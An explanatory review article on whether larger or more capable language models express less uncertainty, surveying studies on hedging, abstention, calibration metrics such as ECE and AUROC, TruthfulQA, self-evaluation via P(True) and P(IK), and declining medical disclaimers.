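# Do more capable language models express less uncertainty? Hedging, calibration and confident fabrication

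## What it means for a language model to express uncertainty

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Millions of people ask them questions, and some of the answers are wrong. A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning, because the reader knows to check it. Researchers measure how often models give such warnings, and whether they give them on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Models have grown much larger in recent years and score far higher on tests. Researchers disagree about whether the warnings have become rarer over the same period, and about whether size or training is responsible.

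Suppose a lawyer gives four models the same supply contract and asks how much notice the buyer must give to end it. Two clauses cover this, and they are not quite consistent. The first model answers "Sixty days." The second answers "It's probably sixty days." The third answers "Sixty days; I'm 70% sure." The fourth answers "Clauses 9 and 14 conflict. Which one did the parties mean to apply?" If the right answer is thirty days, the first three models made the same mistake, but the first gave the lawyer the least reason to check the contract again.

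The "probably" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that marks an answer as uncertain. Hedges are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The "70% sure" is a *stated confidence*, which is how sure the model says it is, in a number or in words. A number is less vague than a hedge, though perhaps not as precise as it looks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to predict the age at which a person would die and to give the chance that the prediction was close. The six ordinary chat models gave a chance that was a multiple of 5% about nine times in ten.

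The reply about the conflicting clauses is an *abstention*, meaning that the model declines to give a definite answer. Here it asks for missing information, but it could also abstain by saying "I don't know." Studies differ in how they classify replies such as "I can't tell from the contract, but it might be sixty days." The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats a reply of that kind as partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition broad enough to include replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as not attempted only when the model gives no answer at all, so it would probably grade "sixty days" as right or wrong. Comparing abstention rates across studies therefore requires checking how each one defines abstention.

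None of the four replies shows the model's *internal confidence*, which is how sure a model appears from its token probabilities (explained below), its internal activations, or the agreement among its answers to the same question asked repeatedly. Internal confidence can differ sharply from how sure the wording sounds. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and none hedged. Anyone who saw all three would conclude that the model didn't know, but an ordinary user sees only one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another, and they ask researchers to state which one they tested.

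### Where the probabilities come from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Given "The notice period is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give 50% to "sixty", 30% to "thirty", and spread the rest thinly over all the others. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a wordy answer gets a lower probability than a short one with the same content, and researchers often correct for length. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which developers train the model first on example responses, then on human feedback, and more recently on rewards for results that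 a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer. Training on checkable rewards has become the main way to make *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These later stages favour replies that people like or that a checker accepts. Neither goal is the same as predicting text well, so a probability of 70% may not mean the same thing after post-training as it did before.

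### Calibration and overconfidence

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Base models are often calibrated although nobody trains them to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time, it would predict text better by moving some probability to other answers. Training consists of small adjustments toward better prediction, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. The paper proves part of this argument and conjectures the rest. In its experiments, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated.

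The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

N is the total number of answers, M is the number of bins, and n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose the lawyer asks one model 20 questions whose answers she already knows, and the model attaches one of three percentages to each of its answers.

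| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points | 2.5 points |

The last column adds up to 12.5 points, an ECE of 0.125. One more right answer in the middle row would raise that row's accuracy to 80% and add 5 points to the total, so 20 questions are far too few to judge a model. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and small differences between published figures may reflect only that choice. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put equal numbers of answers into ten bins, whereas Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and added one for answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

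*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the result is positive. In the lawyer's test, the average confidence is 67.5% and the accuracy 60%, so the model is overconfident by 7.5 points. This is less than the calibration error because the model's confidence was too high at 90% and too low at 30%, and these errors partly cancel. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points, although the gap grew on hard questions and reversed on easy ones. They dropped the few cases (54) in which a model wrote something like "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring it, so their figures cover only confidence given as a percentage and not hedges.

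Buyers can seldom look up how well a model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The lawyer could not use a calibration score, even a perfect one, to decide which answers to check. For that she needs *discrimination*, the tendency of right answers to carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

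The lawyer's 12 right and 8 wrong answers make 96 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 44 of them and ties in 33, which gives an AUROC of 60.5/96, or about 0.63. If the model gave the same 20 answers but attached "60% sure" to each, the usual measure of calibration error would fall from 12.5 points to zero, because 60% of the answers are right. The overconfidence would also disappear. But AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the lawyer could no longer use the model's confidence to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong. If the model instead gave 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, its confidence would separate them perfectly, but it would be very overconfident.

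Real models show milder versions of this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports results for 554 placements by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. When asked, the model gave an average confidence of 55%, close to its actual accuracy, while its raw token probabilities averaged 97%, which is 44 points too high. Yet the stated figures were hardly any better at distinguishing correct placements from errors, with an AUROC of about 0.65 compared with 0.64 for the token probabilities. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and also found that calibration and discrimination were almost uncorrelated when they scored the hedging language in the answers.

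When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, reducing errors by abstaining also means withholding many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining on low-confidence questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. A low abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model answers too readily or its developers accepted more errors to avoid losing as many as half of its correct answers.

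### Three meanings of "larger or more capable"

"Larger or more capable" can mean more parameters, a later generation, or a higher benchmark score. Studies of uncertainty use all three meanings and often switch between them.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cleanest way to study their effect is to train several models alike and vary only the size, as Kadavath and colleagues did with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Outsiders can't do this for the leading commercial models, because their makers do not disclose parameter counts (Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). Even a published count can mislead, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Li found that the total count predicts a model's factual knowledge better than the active count does.

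A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, training data and post-training, so a change in how often models abstain, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has no obvious single cause. To address this, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "scaling up" (more parameters, data and computation) from "shaping up" (tuning and human feedback). It covers the GPT series and two openly released families, LLaMA and BLOOM, which include nine pairs of models matched in size, one tuned and one not.

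Benchmark scores tend to rise with model size, but they can also improve without an increase in size. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, the correlation between score and parameter count across nine open-weight models was 0.82. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had further post-training and the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3, scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also outscored three trillion-parameter models with about half their parameters.

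A trend in one of these need not hold in another, because they track different properties of the model. Better methods let developers fit more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, so that, as Li notes, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on common benchmarks. Isolated facts do not compress this way. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found that factual recall did not improve significantly with release date after controlling for size. The newer, smaller model therefore matches the older one's benchmark scores but has more gaps in its knowledge, so it should abstain more often on factual questions. If it abstains only as often as the older model did, it will give more wrong answers.

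Jackson and colleagues found a pattern like this with 6,000 factual questions, scored so that a wrong answer subtracted as much as a right one added and an abstention left the score unchanged. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, two newer models that do better on general tests. Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's confidence. In a comparison by Tao and colleagues, one Qwen3 model scored about 15 points below GPT-4.1 in accuracy but ranked among the best on all three confidence signals they tested.

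These distinctions matter to the dispute over whether more capable models express less uncertainty, because the main studies compare different kinds of model and measure different signals. Zhou and colleagues say that models avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often as developers scaled them up and tuned them. Kadavath and colleagues say that larger models are better calibrated and better at judging which of their own answers are right. Kalai and colleagues emphasize training and scoring, which reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know".

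## The view that larger models admit ignorance less often

People who hold this view argue that developers have made models more accurate but have also made their failures harder for users to notice. In 2020, language models often responded to questions with largely irrelevant text, so users knew to look elsewhere. Later models nearly always produce something that looks like an answer. More of these answers are right, but the wrong ones look much like the right ones, and users have to catch them.

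The main evidence for this view is a 2024 *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues. The most advanced models it tested were early versions of GPT-4, so its figures describe systems that developers have long since replaced. The argument doesn't depend on those models, though, and later work is relevant to several parts of it.

### Fewer avoided questions, more wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities near a given city, answered science questions, and reorganized information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 15 versions of the instructions for each of the five tasks so that the results would not depend on a single phrasing. They also rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often they expected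 people to get it wrong. They based this estimate on the number of carries for addition and the number of letters for anagrams.

They graded each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant reply is one that doesn't answer the question, whether the model says it doesn't know or drifts off into other text. The correct share rose as models grew and as developers added post-training. The avoidant share fell, but only some of the avoided questions turned into correct answers. The rest turned into errors, and on the whole the models with post-training gave wrong answers more often than the base models did. One of the study's measures is the proportion of failures that take the form of a wrong answer:

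$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{avoidant}}$$

For several of the models with post-training, this exceeded 60%.

The proportion of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoided questions can rise even as a model's answers become more reliable. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a larger one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The proportion rises from 38% (30 of 80) to 88% (35 of 40). A user of the larger model sees more wrong answers overall, but only 37% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 60% for the small model.

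The results on question difficulty are harder to dismiss. Zhou and colleagues found that as questions got harder, accuracy fell but avoidance hardly rose, so the models gave more wrong answers. A model that recognized its limits would avoid hard questions more often than easy ones.

People were poor at catching those errors. In a separate experiment, participants judged whether the models' replies were right, and accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct. In a statement carried by AlphaGalileo, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, who co-wrote the study, concluded that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution".

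The study's broadest claim is that no range of easy tasks is free of error. People could safely give a model every task below some level of difficulty if it made no mistakes there, or if they reliably caught the ones it made. The models did better on easy questions, but even the strongest made some mistakes on the easiest. People reliably caught the mistakes only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where verifying an answer takes little effort.

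### Size, training and unusable replies

The study only partly separated the effect of size from the effect of post-training. Its nine pairs of same-size models isolate the effect of post-training, and the base models within a family give some idea of the effect of size. But the comparison readers tend to remember, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, mixes the two. Post-training also differed between families: Meta tuned its Llama 2 chat models on human preferences, whereas the tuned BLOOM models learned from a large collection of worked tasks, without human preferences. The study therefore supports the claim that avoidance fell as developers built larger and more heavily tuned models, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that size alone was responsible.

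The avoidant category includes replies that wander off topic as well as replies such as "I don't know". Library Learning Space (2024) described only the second kind when it reported that bigger chatbots were more inclined to answer wrongly than to admit ignorance. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a sum with another sum, or with a paragraph about arithmetic. Many of the smallest models' avoidant replies were probably like this. If so, much of the decline in avoidance is a decline in unusable output, and early models never admitted ignorance especially often.

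This weakens the claim that larger models admit ignorance less often. It weakens the worry about users less, because someone who gets a paragraph of rambling has still been warned, even if nobody intended it as a warning. Zhou and colleagues' point about difficulty also still holds, since avoidance that is unrelated to difficulty is of little use whatever its cause.

After finishing the study, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples from four newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B. They reported the same problems, among them a failure to avoid tasks beyond the model's ability. They call these examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't show how common the failures are.

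### Larger models and common falsehoods

The view has a precedent in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to superstition, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. In tests of four families of models in several sizes, the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 (350 million parameters) described what a mirror is, while the largest (175 billion) predicted seven years of bad luck.

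Lin and colleagues argue that a model that predicts text better will more often repeat myths that people often repeat. To check whether odd phrasing explained the largest models' errors, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Lin and colleagues called the pattern on the original questions, where performance gets worse as models grow, inverse scaling. A later paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), attributes the TruthfulQA result to unwanted imitation of the training text.

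TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains nothing false, so "I don't know" and irrelevant remarks both pass. Graders also recorded whether each answer was informative, which separates the truthful answers that gave relevant information from those that didn't. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, using percentages calculated from Lin and colleagues' published results.

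| Family and sizes | True but uninformative | True and informative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion | 22.8% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 18.2% | 63.0% → 79.6% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million to 6 billion | 33.3% → 8.6% | 10.3% → 18.2% | 56.4% → 73.2% |
| GPT-2, 117 million to 1.5 billion | 23.0% → 8.5% | 12.4% → 20.8% | 64.6% → 70.7% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million to 2.8 billion | 50.0% → 34.9% | 8.0% → 19.1% | 42.0% → 46.0% |

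In every family, the largest model gave more false answers than the smallest, but also more answers that were both true and informative. The smallest models were more truthful only because they gave more uninformative replies, which resembles the *Nature* result. The largest GPT-3 model gave informative answers far more often than the smallest, and about the same share of them were true (18.6%, compared with 19.5% for the smallest).

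Lin and colleagues also selected some of the questions to be hard for GPT-3. They tested drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions. On the other 380 questions, which they didn't filter, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest. On the full set it fell more, from 0.330 to 0.209. Filtering exaggerated the decline but did not create it, and GPT-Neo/J showed a similar decline although nobody had filtered the questions against it.

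The prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. When Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, its share of truthful answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, well above that of the smallest version, which is 500 times smaller. Most of the gain came from uninformative replies, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. This suggests that the largest model could withhold answers when prompted to, although the prompt did not make it much more knowledgeable.

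The trend soon reversed in newer models. On a multiple-choice version of the test, accuracy rose again at the largest sizes for Anthropic's models, DeepMind's Gopher and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions of the model scored lower. This is strong evidence that the 2021 pattern was specific to models trained only to imitate text.

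TruthfulQA is an imperfect precedent for failing to admit ignorance. A model that invents a birthday lacks the fact, but one that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck has learned something false. The model may be confident because its training text repeated the claim many times, so teaching it to abstain when unsure might not help.

### Disclaimers across model generations

Counts of avoided questions and false answers are a poor measure of how often models add cautions to their answers. The longest comparison of such cautions across model generations comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) assembled 500 medical questions from common web searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they put each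 question three times to models released from 2022 onward, then searched the replies for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of replies from the 2022 generation, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. In a second test, on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, the researchers compared how often each model gave a disclaimer with how accurately it read the images. More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This is the closest the study comes to linking caution with capability.

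The yearly averages are based on few models, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies, and if the nine models of that year count equally, the other eight averaged little more than 1%. The decline therefore reflects which companies' models fell into which year more than a steady drop. The reported 2025 rate for images is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown. Sharma and colleagues give it as 1.05%, but the rates they list for that year's four models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images.

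A more basic problem is that these disclaimers are not admissions of ignorance. "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer that follows is right or wrong, so it can't help a reader tell which answers to doubt. The researchers also chose not to count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably the more useful warning. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did count it. Four models answered 227 messages that patients with undiagnosed symptoms had sent to online doctors, and 97% of the 908 replies advised the patient to consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the study by Sharma and colleagues, explicitly referred the patient to a professional in 89% of its replies. The advice was also more pressing in more urgent cases, so it carried some information that a fixed disclaimer doesn't.

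Even for explicit disclaimers, the rate depends heavily on the task. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, versions of GPT-4o released during 2024 gave disclaimers for between 11.7% and 0% of mammograms. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave them in 96.9% of its replies. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, found health disclaimers in every text reply from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in none of their replies about images. Both models are newer than any that Sharma and colleagues tested. These results are hard to reconcile with a general disappearance of disclaimers.

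An earlier experiment appears to show the opposite. In 2023 Arthur, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, put 1,000 general questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and a model from Cohere, and found that GPT-4 hedged more often than GPT-3.5. But Arthur counted a reply as a hedge if it closely resembled the sentence "as an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions, emotions, or beliefs". Software scored the resemblance, and any score above 0.6 counted, a cut-off that Arthur describes as somewhat arbitrary. In one published example, both OpenAI models answered the question "Why do you love someone?" by saying that an AI has no feelings, which doesn't express doubt about a fact.

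Sharma and colleagues tested the same two models and found the opposite order, with medical disclaimers in 26.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 16.5% of GPT-4's. The results don't conflict, because the other study counted stock remarks about being an AI. Developers can train either kind of set phrase in or out without changing how well the model recognizes its own mistakes. To support the view, a study would have to show that more capable models write "probably" less often when they are unsure, and neither study does.

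### Errors on easy questions

The *Nature* study's claim about easy tasks has held up better than the study's age would suggest. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark of such tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and three close variants of each. They gave all 544 questions to 18 recent models, six times each.

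On a single attempt, the top five models got 96% to 98% right. The stricter measure is how often a model would answer a problem and its three variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did this for 92.4% of the problems, and the top five averaged 85.8%. Small differences on single attempts can become much larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first and 29.4 points on the second.

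If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would have produced 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors clustered on a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Consistent errors like these are easier to find through repeated testing than occasional ones. The other models were less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

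Most of the errors also came from tasks unlike those Zhou and colleagues tested. All their tasks used text, whereas 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading images. On the benchmark's mathematical and symbolic problems, which are the closest match to their sums and anagrams, GPT-6.2 Astra met the 16-answer standard 98.3% of the time. A range of easy tasks with almost no errors may be emerging, at least for the best model.

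Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it. Most of the models they then evaluated came out later, but the questions still target known weak spots, so the benchmark can show that errors on easy questions persist but not how common they are in everyday use. People working without a calculator or other tools got 90.8% of the original 136 questions right, a lower rate than the best models reached on the full set. Three of the four people who tried a draft question about an event that never happened answered with the name of a real treaty.

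People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for the models. A user who judges a task by how easy it feels will therefore sometimes trust a model on the tasks it does worst. Zhou and colleagues had warned of this mismatch, although in their tests the models also did better on the questions that people found easy.

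These recent models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong replies. This fits the view that models now fail by giving wrong answers rather than by abstaining, though all these questions had answers, so a perfect model would never have needed to abstain. Hedging varied much more. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. When another model graded the same replies, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both rank among the most capable models available, so differences this large between their makers are hard to attribute to capability. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the extra hedging by Anthropic's models could be a useful warning or just a habit of style.

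## The view that larger models judge their own knowledge better

A model that seldom writes "I don't know" may still contain usable information about which of its answers are wrong. The argument that this information improves as models grow goes back to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train honest AI systems, and reasoned that a model must be able to tell what it knows before it can report its confidence faithfully.

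All four models tested were base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The results therefore describe models before post-training, which can damage calibration.

### Asking a model to grade its own answers

The study began with multiple-choice questions whose options were labelled with letters, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter as its next token. If the question was who served as the first US president, and the model gave 90% to the letter beside George Washington, its confidence was 90%. Without the letters, the model would split its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of writing the same answer. With them, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with size in almost every case. Larger models didn't do worse even on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions,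 when the prompt listed the options.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge whether any of them is right. That option is also the closest a multiple-choice test comes to an unanswerable question, so good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model will notice when an answer is missing.

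Kadavath and colleagues studied answers that the models wrote themselves, using a measure they called P(True). The model first answers a question. The researchers then prompt it again with the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming.

Without worked examples, P(True) was of little use because it was usually near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it improved again when the prompt also showed several of the model's other attempts at the question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models' ability to check answers improves faster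 than their ability to produce them. However, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

### Predicting whether the model will know

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's prediction, made before it answers a question, of how often it would be right. The researchers collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model, with an extra output added, to make this prediction. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

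Across the trivia set, putting a relevant article in the prompt also raised P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knew the answer. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%, although the model had been trained to estimate P(IK) only on questions without articles. Short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones.

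This result looks promising for questions about documents, but because all the articles were relevant, a score that rose whenever the prompt contained a plausible text would have produced it too. An experiment with hints for mathematics problems is a better check. Hints from unrelated problems lowered P(IK), as they should, but hints leading to a wrong answer partly misled the model.

P(IK) transferred less well to other kinds of task. The table compares two versions of the largest model, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks listed.

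| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Larger models transferred better, but calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor. The model trained on trivia was usually underconfident, and on the last-word task it gave low scores to nearly everything.

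A high P(IK) might also mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. The score therefore contained a little information about the particular model.

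### Eighty models and three signals

Tao and colleagues tested the view on a much wider range of models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, and compared three signals of confidence: the token probabilities of the reply, a stated confidence from 0 to 100, and the hedging in the answer, which another model converted into a number. Larger models generally did better. The Qwen3 family offers the cleanest comparison because its developers trained models of different sizes under similar conditions. These models can also answer with or without reasoning at length first.

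| Measure | 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 32 billion, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 59% | 70% | 84% |
| Calibration error, token probabilities | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Calibration error, hedging | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
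| AUROC, hedging | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Calibration improved with size on all three signals, but discrimination improved less consistently. The smallest model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the 8-billion-parameter model did as well as one four times its size.

Hedging appears to separate right answers from wrong ones best in the smallest model. Tao and colleagues attribute this to replies that ignored the instructions. The model that scored the hedging rated these replies as very uncertain, and many were wrong. Garbled output from weak models can therefore be mistaken for self-knowledge, much as it was mistaken for caution in the avoidant replies that Zhou and colleagues counted.

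Reasoning often helped more than size did. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a calibration error of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.78 for stated confidence, better on both than the 32-billion-parameter model without it. Across the 80 models, hedging separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, where answers depend more on remembered facts.

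On remembered facts, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration error fell with size in most model families. However, the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma models.

### Updating on new evidence

A model that judges its own knowledge well should also change its confidence by the right amount when it learns something. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this on base models from five families. Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two competing possibilities, A and B, and a piece of evidence, e, it can be written as:

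$$\log\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(B\mid e)}-\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}$$

The left side is how much the evidence shifts the model's odds between A and B. The right side is how much it should shift them, given the probability the model assigns to the evidence under A and under B. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers obtained each probability from a separate prompt and measured how closely the two sides correlated across 6,460 such combinations.

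The correlation rose with model size, from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion in the Llama 3 family. Across all the models, the correlation between this figure and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91. But every model changed its probabilities too little. If a model starts at 50% for Austen and treats the remark about social observers as four times as likely to come from an Austen reader, it should move to 80%. The largest Qwen 2.5 model moved, on average, about half as far as the theorem requires on a logarithmic scale, which would take it only to about 66%.

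The largest model in the study had about 14 billion parameters, and an earlier study that Imran and colleagues cite found no such gain in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Consistency is also a weaker property than calibration, because a model can revise its beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and still be wrong about how likely the evidence was.

### Predicting age at death

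It is hard to judge confidence on ordinary questions because each answer is either right or wrong. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with LifeEval, the test in which 11 models predicted ages at death. Each prompt gave a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The model guessed the age at death and gave the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, if the model guessed 78 for a man who had reached 25 and the range was 5 years, US government life tables gave the share of such men who die between 73 and 83. The researchers could therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, and make the question harder or easier by changing the range.

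| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that the guess was within range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

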